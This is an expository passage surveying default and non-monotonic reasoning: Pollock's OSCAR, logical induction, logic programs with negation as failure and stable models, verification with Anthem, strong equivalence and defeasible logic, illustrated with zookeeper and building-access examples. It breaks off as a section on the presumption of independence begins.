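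Default logic does best because its defaults are rules of inference, which a reasoner can use without believing that they always hold. It runs into trouble when the facts include a complete list of the birds and the statement that at least one of them doesn't fly. With 100 birds there are 100 extensions, each with a different flightless bird. A sceptical reasoner concludes nothing about any particular bird, but it concludes that exactly one can't fly, since that is true in every extension. Perlis objected that "most birds fly" should suggest a few exceptions and leave the number open. With our figures, the chance that exactly one of the 100 birds can't fly is only about 3 per cent.

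### Replacing beliefs with probabilities

Chan denies that a rational agent has to be Socratic. It only needs to believe that some of its beliefs are possibly or probably false, which is consistent with all of them being true.

Chan also disputes Perlis's evidence that the zookeeper holds contradictory beliefs. Perlis had pointed out that the keeper won't leave any cage open, which suggests he thinks each bird can fly, yet he worries when the vet is late, because he thinks some birds are ill. Chan replies that actions depend on what is at stake as well as beliefs. Let p be the probability that an eagle is too sick to fly, and suppose keeping it is worth 1 and losing it 0. If shutting the door does the eagle no harm, the expected gain from shutting it is 1 − p. The keeper should therefore shut the door even if he is 90 per cent sure the eagle can't fly.

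Now suppose that a sick eagle will die if the door stays shut and recover if it is open, and that a healthy eagle is worth u more than a dead one. The expected gain from shutting the door becomes

(1 − p) − pu.

If p is 0.1 and u is 20, this is −1.1. The keeper should therefore open the door even though he is 90 per cent sure that the eagle is well and will escape, so his actions are a poor guide to what he believes.

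This is a good answer to the zoo story, but it doesn't refute the theorem. If a reasoner flatly believes whatever is 95 per cent probable, it has no good reason to treat an admission that is 99.4 per cent probable as only probable. To escape the theorem, it has to stop jumping to conclusions altogether and keep the probabilities. Nutter had already complained, in *What Else Is Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logics?*, that non-monotonic systems lose the distinction between fully justified inferences and reasonable presumptions.

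Chan doesn't go that far. In his main example, a laboratory reports that some of ten eagles are sick but has mixed up the blood samples. He recommends choosing one extension, which means arbitrarily picking one eagle as sick and concluding that the other nine are well. If exactly one is sick, this gives ten correct conclusions with probability 0.1 and eight otherwise, or 8.2 on average. Chan's keeper has consistent beliefs, but he averages 0.8 fewer correct conclusions than a keeper who believes each eagle is well, who is right about nine.

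For a reasoner that keeps probabilities, we can still prove accuracy within a stated error. If each of n conclusions has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the probability that all of them are true is at least 1 − nε, whether or not they are independent. To guarantee a 95 per cent probability that the conclusions about all 100 birds are true, we would need 99.95 per cent for each bird. The proof needs the individual probabilities as premises, and a reasoner that acts on them also needs values for the outcomes.

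### Refusing to join beliefs together

The keeper could instead believe each of the 101 sentences and refuse to join them with "and". Perlis thinks real zookeepers do this. He calls such a reasoner quasi-consistent, meaning that its beliefs entail a contradiction but it doesn't believe both X and not-X for any sentence X.

Suppose a reasoner believes exactly the sentences with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Any 19 of its beliefs are consistent together, because the probability that at least one is false is at most 19 × 5, or 95 per cent, so there is some chance that all are true. Twenty beliefs can be inconsistent, as in a fair lottery where exactly one of 20 tickets will win and the reasoner believes of each ticket that it will lose.

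So a plan that depends on a few beliefs is safe from contradiction, though it may still be unlikely to work. The reasoner also loses the rule that lets it join any two conclusions, and it loses Cautious Monotony, as in the example of the birds with leg rings. Perlis also objects that refusing to deduce a contradiction doesn't make the beliefs compatible. An intelligent reasoner should be able to notice the conflict and respond to it.

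### Containing the contradiction

Perlis's own answer is to let contradictions happen and treat them as signs that something needs fixing. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* describes logics in which reasoning takes time and a contradiction does not let the reasoner derive every sentence. The reasoner can spot a direct contradiction and correct it as part of its reasoning.

In one everyday example from Perlis's *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, a man thinks he sees his wife drive past in her car, which he believes is at the garage. For a moment he has evidence for both beliefs, and he is careful about what he infers from either. Then he sees that the number plate isn't hers and rejects the new belief. Perlis criticises theories of belief change that automatically accept whichever belief arrived last. Perlis later proposed, in *Consistency at the Core of Commonsense*, that a modest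 error-handling component might be enough to keep a reasoner working with inconsistent data.

This approach suits systems that nobody could prove consistent. Perlis expects that a household robot would leave the factory with hidden contradictions among its beliefs. Its designers could still prove that it follows a rule for containing them, such as "if X and not-X are both on the list of beliefs, use neither as a premise until one of them has gone". A program can always check a finite list for such pairs, but no program can carry out Reiter's consistency test in every case.

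The rule works only when the reasoner explicitly holds both a belief and its negation. The keeper's 101 beliefs contain no such pair until she deduces not-F₁₀₀ from the others. The rule then makes her suspend her belief about bird 100, though if she had taken the birds in the opposite order, she would have suspended her belief about bird 1. She can't find out which conclusions are wrong without testing the birds. Perlis suggests that she treat all 100 conclusions as tentative again. That makes her beliefs consistent, but only until she next has to decide which cages need a roof.

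## OSCAR and logical induction: guarantees that hold only in the limit

Perlis's zookeeper could go on for ever making her conclusions tentative and then relying on them again. Pollock's program OSCAR also revises its beliefs, but he wanted a proof that each belief would eventually settle. Logical inductors, which give changing probabilities to mathematical sentences, come with similar proofs. Both kinds of proof assume a reasoner that runs for ever, and in general nobody can tell when it has reached its final answer.

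OSCAR records every argument it constructs in what Pollock calls an inference graph. Some links run from premises to the conclusion OSCAR drew from them, and others run from a defeater to whatever it attacks. Whenever the graph grows, OSCAR recomputes which arguments are undefeated, and it believes only their conclusions.

Each step in an argument follows a rule that Pollock calls a reason-schema. Some of these rules are deductive, and others are defaults, such as "what looks red is red" and "what was true earlier is still true". The second default weakens with time, and its strength after time t is 2dᵗ − 1, where d is a number slightly below 1. If d is 0.99 and t is in hours, the strength is 0.98 after an hour, 0.57 after a day, and zero after about 69 hours. So OSCAR would not assume that a gun loaded years ago is still loaded.

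Pollock gets the intended answer to the Yale shooting problem by adding two rules. The first is a default that lets OSCAR infer that a man is dead from the fact that someone fired a loaded gun at him. The second lets such causal knowledge undercut the assumption that he is still alive. The first rule runs only from the shot to the death, so OSCAR can't use it to infer from the man's survival that the gun was unloaded.

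### Herbert and the swans

To decide what to believe, OSCAR labels the arguments in its graph. It labels an argument "defeated" if at least one of its defeaters is undefeated, and "undefeated" if all its defeaters are defeated. An argument without defeaters is therefore undefeated. OSCAR labels as many arguments as these rules allow. If it can do this in more than one way, an argument counts as undefeated only if it is undefeated in all of them.

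In an example from Pollock, you have seen many swans, all of them white, and you conclude that all swans are white. This argument has no defeaters yet, so you believe its conclusion.

Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all swans are white. If his testimony is as strong as your observations, each argument is a defeater for the other. We can label yours undefeated and Herbert's defeated, or the other way round. Neither argument is undefeated in both labellings, so you give up your belief without adopting Herbert's.

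Finally Simon, who is very reliable, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's argument has no defeaters, so it is undefeated and Herbert's is defeated. Your argument that all swans are white then has no undefeated defeater, so you believe its conclusion again. Pollock calls this reinstatement.

If you hear all this on different days, your belief changes because of new information. But if OSCAR starts with the sightings and both remarks in memory and constructs the three arguments one after another, its belief changes in the same way through reasoning alone. After two arguments it has done more work than after one, yet it is further from its final answer.

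This labelling also handles the dinner party that had no extension in Reiter's logic, where Ann comes unless Bea does, Bea comes unless Cal does, and Cal comes unless Ann does. If we label the argument that Ann is coming "undefeated", the rules make Cal's defeated, Bea's undefeated, and therefore Ann's defeated, which is a contradiction. Starting with "defeated" also leads to a contradiction. All three arguments therefore stay unlabelled, and OSCAR doesn't believe that any guest is coming.

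Pollock arrived at these rules after changing his definition of undefeated arguments more than once, as Prakken and Horty note in *An appreciation of John Pollock’s work on the computational study of argument*. The changes affect what a reasoner should believe. Suppose there is normally a meeting on Tuesdays, but Carol says this week's is cancelled. Ann and Bob both say Carol is guessing, but Ann says she has been in Leeds all week and Bob says she has been in York. One labelling accepts Ann's story and another accepts Bob's, but Carol's argument is defeated in both, so OSCAR believes the meeting is on. Under Pollock's 1987 definition, none of the four arguments is undefeated, so the reasoner has no view about the meeting.

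### Warrant and trial and error

A belief that is undefeated in the current graph is justified, but it may not be warranted. Pollock calls a conclusion warranted if it would be undefeated once the reasoner had constructed every possible argument from its current inputs. In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), he describes warrant as "justification in the limit".

We would like OSCAR to output the warranted conclusions and nothing else, but in first-order logic no program can even list them all without mistakes, for the reason we met in Reiter's default logic. Pollock therefore asks for less:

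1. if a proposition is warranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage where it is justified and stays justified;
2. if a proposition is unwarranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage where it is unjustified and stays unjustified.

Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold introduced this way of computing an answer in separate papers in 1965. Putnam described it as trial and error, in which the machine may change its answer any finite number of times and only its last answer counts. The program that answers "satisfiable" for a first-order sentence until it finds a refutation works this way, and an observer can't always tell whether it has given its last answer.

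Better programming won't remove this uncertainty. If the machine could always signal that it had given its last answer, we could wait for the signal and so decide for any sentence whether it is satisfiable, which no program can do. The same goes for OSCAR. If it eventually marked every warranted conclusion as settled, and never marked anything else, the marked conclusions would be a complete list of the warranted ones, which no program can produce in general.

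Logicians call a set Δ₂ if a trial-and-error machine can settle what belongs to it. Pollock says his 1995 book *Cognitive Carpentry* proves that the warranted conclusions form such a set if the reason-schemas are "well behaved". He says OSCAR implements the idea, and he claimed at the time that no other working system could reason defeasibly with the whole of first-order logic.

Some condition on the reason-schemas is necessary. Suppose that Sue discredits Simon, Sam discredits Sue, and so on for ever, with each new witness discrediting only the one before. OSCAR finds these arguments one at a time, so its belief about the swans changes with each new witness and never settles. We can label the witnesses in the infinite graph in two ways, and Simon's argument is defeated in one of them. Your argument and Herbert's are then tied again, so yours is not undefeated in every labelling. The belief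 is therefore unwarranted, and OSCAR should eventually drop it for good.

Even with well-behaved schemas, the guarantee holds only for one fixed set of inputs. A robot whose camera delivers a new image every second may never spend long enough on one set for its beliefs to settle. Also, although each proposition settles at some stage, there may be no stage by which all of them have settled.

The standard also requires only that OSCAR follow its rules. If a programmer adds a schema that treats whatever Herbert says as true, with no defeaters, OSCAR will settle on Herbert's mistakes. Spohn, in *Pollock’s Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions*, objects that Pollock's theory is entirely computational and therefore deficient as an account of how one ought to reason. A proof of convergence doesn't answer this objection, because it takes the reason-schemas as given.

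### A market in mathematical sentences

OSCAR either believes a sentence or doesn't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises it as it reasons. Standard probability theory doesn't allow probabilities to change through reasoning alone. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what it follows from. So someone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit, even if she has never calculated it.

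Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. Each day the reasoner sets its prices, and traders buy and sell at them.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover publishes this theorem on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $4.50 at risk, because by the tenth purchase the shares are certain to pay. By day 100 she is $50 ahead, and her profit grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. They call a reasoner a logical inductor if its prices can't be exploited by any trader whose strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

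"Logical Induction" proves that a program can meet its criterion. The program goes through a list of all the traders the criterion covers, admits one more each day, and combines their trades, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then finds prices at which the combined trader can make only a tiny profit that day, whatever turns out to be true. The traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change, because otherwise such prices might not exist. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", traded as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share is underpriced. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the share is worthless. A trader who bought heavily below 50 cents and sold heavily at 50 cents or above would therefore profit at any price.

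Many properties follow from the criterion, and each proof describes a trader who would profit if the property failed. One such property is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. Suppose instead that the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 40 and sell it when the price rose above 60. She would make at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk, so she would exploit the market, which the criterion rules out.

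The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. The price of a theorem approaches $1, and the price of a refutable sentence approaches zero. If two sentences are provably incompatible, the price of "one or the other" approaches the sum of their prices. If it didn't, the three prices might settle at 30 cents, 40 cents and 80 cents. A trader could then sell "one or the other" for 80 cents and buy the two sentences for 70. What she owns will be worth what she owes whatever happens, so she keeps 10 cents, and she can do it again the next day.

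Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it is easy to be right about theorems in the limit. A program could price every sentence at zero and change a sentence's price to $1 when someone proves it. The researchers care more about prices that become reasonable before there is a proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general, and running it on input n takes 2ⁿ days. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, long before the program would finish running. Similarly, if there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

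These theorems resemble a claim of accuracy at a stated rate, but they too hold only from some unspecified day on. A version for calibration shows how weak such a guarantee may be at any one time. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular distant digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50 per cent. If the cluster of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true. If the next cluster turns out false, at most 10 per cent are. The proportion of true sentences may swing like this for ever. For such sequences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

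Garrabrant and colleagues also note that no computable reasoner whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can become certain of every true generalisation of the form "every number has property F" as it confirms more and more instances.

### No date for the last price

Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within 25 cents of its limit. We could look up the price on the following day and answer "yes" if it was above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. The answer would be "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one.

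No program can do that if the theory is consistent and can describe computations. Such a theory contains a sentence that amounts to "the program answers *no* when given this sentence". If the program answers "no", we can prove the sentence by writing out the computation, so the program should have answered "yes". If it answers "yes", we can refute the sentence in the same way, and it should have answered "no".

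Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, which rules out calculating even a date that is correct only for theorems. Suppose a program could calculate a day after which any given sentence, if it is a theorem, costs more than 99 cents, and could do the same for every other price below $1. We could then run two searches on any sentence, one for a proof and one for a day on which its price is too low for a theorem at that date. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If it isn't provable, the second search succeeds, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of an unprovable sentence and its price settles somewhere below $1. The searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

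So when a conjecture's price has stayed at 97 cents for a year, it may be close to its limit, or a refutation may appear tomorrow and send it to zero. The price would then fall because of further reasoning, with no change in the axioms, just as OSCAR retracts a conclusion when it finds Simon's argument in its own memory.

### Acting before the limit

Pollock accepts that a reasoner may never be able to stop reasoning. But he says an agent has to act, so it must act on the beliefs that are justified now. He uses planning to show that waiting can be worse than acting. Suppose a household robot has one plan for filling the kettle and another for mending the tap, which involves turning off the water. Before combining the plans, it should check that neither spoils the other. Pollock proves that if no program can decide in every case whether one plan threatens another, a planner that has to rule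 out all threats first may never finish. His planner instead assumes that there are no threats, keeps looking for them, and uses the best plan it has when it has to act.

He also separates what to believe from what to do. *Justification and Defeat* compares choosing between two equally good picnic sites with treating a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases equally well. In both cases one should have no belief about which option is right. The picnickers should choose at random, since either site is better than staying at home. But suppose the right treatment is worth 10 to the patient, the wrong one −50, and no treatment 0. Treating at random is then worth (10 − 50)/2 = −20 on average, so the doctor should wait, whereas a doctor who had picked a disease at random and believed the patient had it would have gone ahead with treatment.

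This is good advice about known ties, but it doesn't help with defeaters the reasoner hasn't found yet. Suppose one copy of OSCAR has searched for defeaters for a second and another has searched for a year, and neither has found any. Both have justified beliefs of the same strength. In Pollock's program, the default for perception has strength 0.98, which measures how good a reason perception is and doesn't depend on how long OSCAR has searched. Someone deciding whether to act now or think for another hour needs to know how likely the extra hour is to change the answer, and OSCAR doesn't provide that probability.

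A logical inductor at least assigns a probability to each open question, which an agent could weigh against the stakes. But none of the theorems guarantees that the probability it gives a particular sentence today is accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its probabilities on any finite number of days. We could replace those for the first million days with random numbers without affecting any limit. A version of OSCAR would likewise meet Pollock's standard even if it believed nonsense for a thousand years before starting to reason properly.

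The guarantees are more useful for ruling reasoners out. A reasoner that never reconsiders a default breaks the second half of Pollock's standard, because it may keep an unwarranted belief forever. One that waits for proof that a conclusion has no defeaters breaks the first half, because some warranted conclusions have no such proof. More time wouldn't fix either reasoner. But a reasoner that meets the standard may still be wrong for as long as anyone uses it, so we have to look at how it performs.

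There is little evidence on how soon OSCAR's default conclusions settle. Pollock compared OSCAR with OTTER, a respected theorem prover, on 163 problems. OSCAR failed on 3 and OTTER on 16, and where both succeeded OSCAR was about 40 times faster on average. But these were deductive problems, in which a proof is final once found, so the comparison doesn't show when a default conclusion will stop changing. Pollock thought ordinary benchmarks unsuitable for default reasoning because no two systems encode a problem in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm impractical. It is extremely slow, and users can't direct it to work on a particular question. They suggested trying a few simple traders in a limited domain but left open whether this would work.

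Anyone who needs an answer by a deadline, with a proof that it won't change unless the premises do, has to use a more restricted language than OSCAR and logical inductors do. If they can restrict the rules so that the search for defeaters provably ends by the deadline, they can wait for it to finish.

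## Logic programs with negation as failure: where proofs succeed

Programmers have used one such restricted language since the 1970s. A logic program is a list of facts and rules. One that decides who may enter a building needs only a single rule:

access(X) ← staff(X), not suspended(X).

The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any person. The facts come from two lists of names, for example

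staff(ann), staff(ben), suspended(ben).

Ann has access because she is on the staff list and nothing in the program shows that she is suspended. If we add suspended(ann), she loses access. The rule is therefore a default, and "not suspended(X)" is its unless-clause.

In *Negation as Failure*, Clark (1978) defined this "not" exactly, allowing a program to conclude not-P if every possible proof of P fails. For example, the program establishes that Ann is not suspended by searching for a fact or rule that would yield suspended(ann) and finding none. It only has to try the rules whose conclusion is P, whereas Reiter's consistency test has to take account of everything classical logic can derive.

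Clark's rule is a cautious version of the closed-world assumption, which treats every simple statement that doesn't follow from the program as false. They give different results when the search for a proof never ends. Suppose the only rule about suspensions is "Ann is suspended if Ann is suspended". The statement "Ann is suspended" doesn't follow from this rule, so it is false under the closed-world assumption. But a program that tries to prove it loops forever, so the search never fails and Clark's rule never applies.

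The assumption is sensible only if someone would have recorded the exceptions. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a program that books holidays infers that a resort is away from the beach unless it has been told otherwise. This works because anyone describing a beach resort would mention the beach.

### From "if" to "if and only if"

Our rule states that staff who aren't suspended have access, but not that nobody else does. Clark's completion of the program adds this:

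for every X, access(X) if and only if staff(X) and not suspended(X).

The "not" in a program's completion is the ordinary "not" of classical logic. Clark showed that every conclusion reached by negation as failure follows classically from the completion. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proved the converse for programs whose rules don't contain "not". So when a search for P fails, not-P has an ordinary finite proof from the completion. Reiter later used the same kind of completion in his successor-state axioms.

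We want a proof that covers every possible staff list and suspension list, so we shouldn't fix the names in advance. Fandinno, Lifschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Tight Logic Programs with anthem and Vampire*, treat such lists as inputs, which the completion leaves open. They prove that, whatever the inputs, the program's results satisfy the completion. This lets us prove that nobody on the suspension list has access:

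1. Suppose that someone on the suspension list has access.
2. By the completion, anyone who has access is not on the suspension list.
3. So this person both is and isn't on the list, which is impossible.

With 100 employees there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible suspension lists, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and these three lines cover them all. "Ann has access" is still a default conclusion and may not hold tomorrow, but "nobody on the suspension list has access" holds whatever names we add to either list.

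### Stable models

The "results" in that theorem are the program's stable models, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined in 1988. To find them, we replace X by each name in turn and guess which simple statements are true. If a rule contains "not P" and P is in the guess, we delete the rule. We then delete every remaining "not" condition and apply the remaining rules until they yield nothing new. The guess is a stable model if the rules yield exactly the statements in it.

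For Ann and Ben, our guess contains the three facts and access(ann). We delete Ben's rule because suspended(ben) is in the guess. Ann's rule becomes "Ann has access if she is on the staff", which yields access(ann), so the guess is stable.

Finding a stable model, like finding one of Reiter's extensions, involves guessing a set and checking it, but the check looks up atoms in the guessed set instead of testing consistency. Deciding whether a finite program without variables has a stable model is NP-complete, so it is about as hard as testing satisfiability and probably easier than deciding whether a default theory has an extension. A program can still have several stable models or none. Answer set programmers use this by writing rules whose stable models are the solutions to a problem. For example, a program for placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another has 92 stable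 models, one for each solution.

The completion can allow more than the stable models do. Suppose we also admit visitors:

access(X) ← vouches(Y, X), access(Y), not suspended(X).

If two strangers vouch for each other and there are no staff, the completion is satisfied when both have access, each because the other does. But neither has access in a stable model, because each could get in only after the other. Our proof about suspended people still works, because both rules require that X is not suspended. But we can't use the completion to prove that nobody gets in when there are no staff, although this is true in every stable model.

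Fandinno and colleagues prove that the completion and the stable models match exactly if the program is "tight", meaning that no chain of rules leads from a predicate back to itself without passing through a "not". The visitor rule breaks this condition because it defines access in terms of itself.

### A rule for administrators

Suppose that someone now adds a second rule to the original program:

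access(X) ← admin(X).

The completion becomes

for every X, access(X) if and only if admin(X), or staff(X) and not suspended(X).

If Ben is a suspended administrator, he can now get in. The earlier proof is still correct for the old program, whose completion it used. But adding a rule about access replaces the old "if and only if" with a weaker one, whereas adding an axiom to a classical theory leaves the old axioms in place. So the property still holds when we add names to the lists, but may not when we add arbitrary rules.

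It does persist if every new rule for access includes the condition "not suspended(X)", because the second step of the proof still works. We can get a stronger guarantee from a constraint, which is a rule without a conclusion:

← access(X), suspended(X).

A constraint eliminates every stable model in which all its conditions are true, so no stable model will give a suspended person access, whatever rules anyone adds later. But if Ben is a suspended administrator, the program now has no stable model, so it doesn't give an answer about Ann either. The designer has to decide what the door should do in that case.

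### Proofs by machine

Programs with more rules need longer proofs, and a tool called Anthem automates the search for them. The user supplies a program and a specification in first-order logic. Anthem checks that the program is tight, forms its completion, and passes the completion and the specification to Vampire, an automated theorem prover for classical logic, which tries to derive each from the other. If both derivations succeed, the program produces exactly the outputs that the specification allows, for every input that meets the user's stated assumptions.

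A full specification of our access program would only repeat its completion. We could instead use Anthem to prove only one direction, that the program has the property "nobody on the suspension list has access". A full specification is more useful when it describes the result differently from the program. *Anthem 2.0* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a program that finds the primes from a to b. The program multiplies pairs of numbers, starting from 2, and treats a number as prime unless it is one of the products. The specification instead defines a prime as a number with no divisor between 1 and itself.

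This comes close to proving that the program does what was intended, because the specification states the intent separately from the rules. But the specification may be wrong too. The user has to assume that a is greater than 1. If she allows a to be 1, the program wrongly lists 1 as a prime. It still matches the specification, which also counts 1 as a prime because there are no numbers between 1 and itself.

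Fandinno and colleagues tested Anthem 2.0 on 13 problems with a five-minute limit. It proved ten without help, each in under two seconds on eight processor cores. It timed out on the other three, but proved them in 1.7 to 29.5 seconds once someone supplied intermediate steps.

One of those three was the frame problem. Two programs solve it in different ways, and Anthem proved that they give the same output for stories of any length. The proof needed one hint, that whatever the program locates somewhere is a person, which Anthem proved by induction on time. These programs aren't tight, because a fact may be true now only because it was true a moment ago. They meet a weaker condition called local tightness, but nobody has an effective procedure for checking this, so a person has to prove it by hand and switch off Anthem's check.

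Anthem covers integer arithmetic and simple choices, but not aggregates, which a rule such as "admit X if fewer than 50 people are inside" would need. *Deductive Systems for Logic Programs with Counting* (2025) deals with programs that count. Fandinno and colleagues also warn that a failed run doesn't show that the program is wrong, since Vampire may not have found an existing proof. A successful run is reliable only if the tool is sound. According to *Relating Answer Set Programming and Many-sorted Logics for Formal Verification* (2025), the earlier prototype's behaviour had diverged from the theory behind it, which was one reason for rebuilding it.

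### Programs that agree under every addition

A programmer who tidies up a few rules in a large program wants to know that the change makes no difference, whatever the other rules are. It isn't enough to compare the stable models of the old and new rules on their own. Consider two programs with one line each:

access(ann) ← not suspended(ann).

access(ann).

Suppose two programs each have a single stable model, in which Ann has access. If we add suspended(ann) to both, she keeps access only under the second. Two programs are strongly equivalent if they have the same stable models whatever we add to both, so these two are not.

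There are infinitely many possible additions, so we can't check them one by one. We don't have to, because Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde (2001) proved in *Strongly equivalent logic programs* that two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they are equivalent in the logic of here-and-there, which is monotonic and slightly weaker than classical logic.

An interpretation in this logic has two worlds, called "here" and "there", and whatever is true here is also true there. A simple statement may be true in both worlds, only there, or in neither. "Not P" is true in either world only if P is false there. A rule must hold in both worlds. In terms of stable models, "there" is the guess and "here" is what we have derived so far. A stable model corresponds to an interpretation that has the same truths in both worlds and satisfies the program, but would no longer satisfy it if we made any of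 those truths false here and left "there" unchanged.

One half of the theorem is now easy to prove. Suppose P and Q are equivalent in this logic, and let R be any addition.

1. The same interpretations satisfy P and Q.
2. An interpretation satisfies P together with R if it satisfies both, and likewise for Q. So the same interpretations satisfy P with R and Q with R.
3. Which models are stable depends only on which interpretations satisfy the program. So P with R and Q with R have the same stable models.

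The second step works because the logic is monotonic, so an addition can only rule out interpretations. This is why the guarantee survives every addition to the programs, even though the programs are non-monotonic. *Characterization of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs in Intermediate Logics* recommends replacing the non-monotonic logic with a monotonic one because this simplifies verification. But the guarantee is only that the two programs agree, so if both contain the rule for administrators, both may let Ben in.

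Classical logic would be too coarse for this test. It treats "Ann has access unless she is suspended" and "Ann is suspended unless she has access" as equivalent, since both amount to "Ann has access or is suspended". As programs, however, the first gives her access and the second suspends her. Suppose "Ann has access" is true only in the "there" world, and "Ann is suspended" is true in neither world. The first rule fails in the "here" world, because Ann is neither suspended nor has access in that world. The second rule holds in both worlds, because "not access" is false in both.

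With ten simple statements there are at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, interpretations, and a program can try them all. *Strong Equivalence Made Easy* shows that testing strong equivalence is no harder than testing whether two programs have the same stable models on their own. Once rules contain variables that range over unlimited domains, no program can decide every case. Anthem then translates the question into classical logic by making two copies of each predicate. Our access rule becomes

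if staff-here(X) and not suspended-there(X), then access-here(X);

if staff-there(X) and not suspended-there(X), then access-there(X).

Anthem also adds axioms by which whatever is true here is true there.

Otten and Schaub (2026), in *Implementing the First-Order Logic of Here and There*, present four provers for this logic. They had only a few problems from real logic programs, so they tested mainly on a library of formulas for a related logic. One of the provers probably can't prove every valid formula, yet it proved significantly more of the test problems than the one based directly on the logic's own rules. Otten and Schaub also had to correct a rule in the published proof system they started from. With the original rule, one could prove "p is false, or p-or-p is false" for any p, which means the same as "p is false".

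### Defeasible logic

The philosopher Donald Nute developed another restricted language, defeasible logic, in which the designer can rank the rules. Our access policy becomes

r₁: staff(X) ⇒ access(X),

r₂: suspended(X) ⇒ not access(X),

with r₂ ranked above r₁. The double arrow marks a default. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*, also describe strict rules, which have no exceptions, and rules that can only block a conclusion. For example, the fact that an animal is heavy may stop us concluding that it flies without showing that it doesn't.

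To prove by default that Ben has access, we need a rule for access that applies to him. We must also show that the strict rules don't prove he lacks access. Finally, for every rule against access, we must show either that it doesn't apply or that a higher-ranked rule for access does.

Suppose Ben is suspended and we add r₃: admin(X) ⇒ access(X), without ranking it. Rule r₂ applies to Ben and no rule outranks it, so we can't prove that he has access. The policy therefore still holds after the addition that made it fail in the logic program, and it would hold after any number of new default rules for access, as long as nobody ranks one above r₂. A strict rule for administrators would still give Ben access, because strict proofs ignore defaults. We also can't prove that Ben doesn't have access, since r₂ doesn't outrank r₃, so the door must open only when there is a proof of access.

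Defeasible logic never has to retract a conclusion after further reasoning from the same premises, as OSCAR may. A proof must deal with all the opposing rules before it reaches its conclusion, so no later step can overturn it. A program can go through the rules repeatedly, marking each statement as proved or as provably unprovable, until a round adds no new marks. Since no mark is removed, the number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of statements. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues say in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics* that, under certain restrictions, the time needed for propositional theories grows only polynomially.

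In 1993, David Billington proved that the default rules never introduce a contradiction. They may leave a question open. Given the rule p ⇒ p, for example, we can prove neither p nor that p is unprovable. Antoniou and colleagues show that this can't happen if no chain of rules leads back to where it started. In that case, the default conclusions are exactly those that belong to every stable model of a corresponding logic program.

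This speed means that the reasoner misses some conclusions. In the doves and hawks example, Reiter's sceptical reasoner concludes that Nixon is politically active. Defeasible logic can't prove this, because it can't first prove either that he is a dove or that he is a hawk.

### A suspension recorded late

For the access program, we can prove three of the four claims. We can prove conformity because the lists are finite and the program only looks up names. We can prove match with intent to the extent that someone has stated the intent as a formula, such as "nobody on the suspension list has access". Persistence holds for new names while the rules stay fixed, and for new rules too if we include the constraint. The fourth, accuracy, also requires the lists to be correct.

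Suppose the personnel office suspends Ben at nine, but the clerk doesn't add his name to the list until noon. Ben walks in at ten. Because he wasn't on the list, the program has followed its rule and the theorem is still true. The constraint and the ranked rules make no difference. We could add the premise "everyone who is suspended is on the list" and prove that no suspended person gets in. That proof would be valid, but its premise would have been false from nine until noon. If the company suspends 40 people a year and the clerk takes three hours each time, suspended people can get in for a total of 120 hours a year.

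The designer can instead require evidence that someone is not suspended. McCarthy's example was a school bus that has to cross a railway line. It shouldn't cross merely because the driver has no information about a train, but only if the driver knows that none is coming. For the building, the rule could be

access(X) ← staff(X), cleared(X),

where the personnel office clears each person every morning. This rule has no unless-clause, so it is no longer a default, and a missing entry keeps people out instead of letting them in. If the clerk is ill, Ann can't get to work. And if the office cleared Ben at eight, he can still walk in at ten.

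## The presumption of independence: default estimates that more argument can worsen

The access program can finish checking whether Ann is suspended because it has only a short list to search. Mathematicians have no such list for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Mathematicians still have a good estimate of how common twin primes are, based on a default that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence.

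Let E[X] be the average value of X. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

Under the presumption of independence, we estimate how often two events both happen by multiplying their probabilities. If we later notice a relation between them, we revise the estimate.

### Twin primes and consecutive primes

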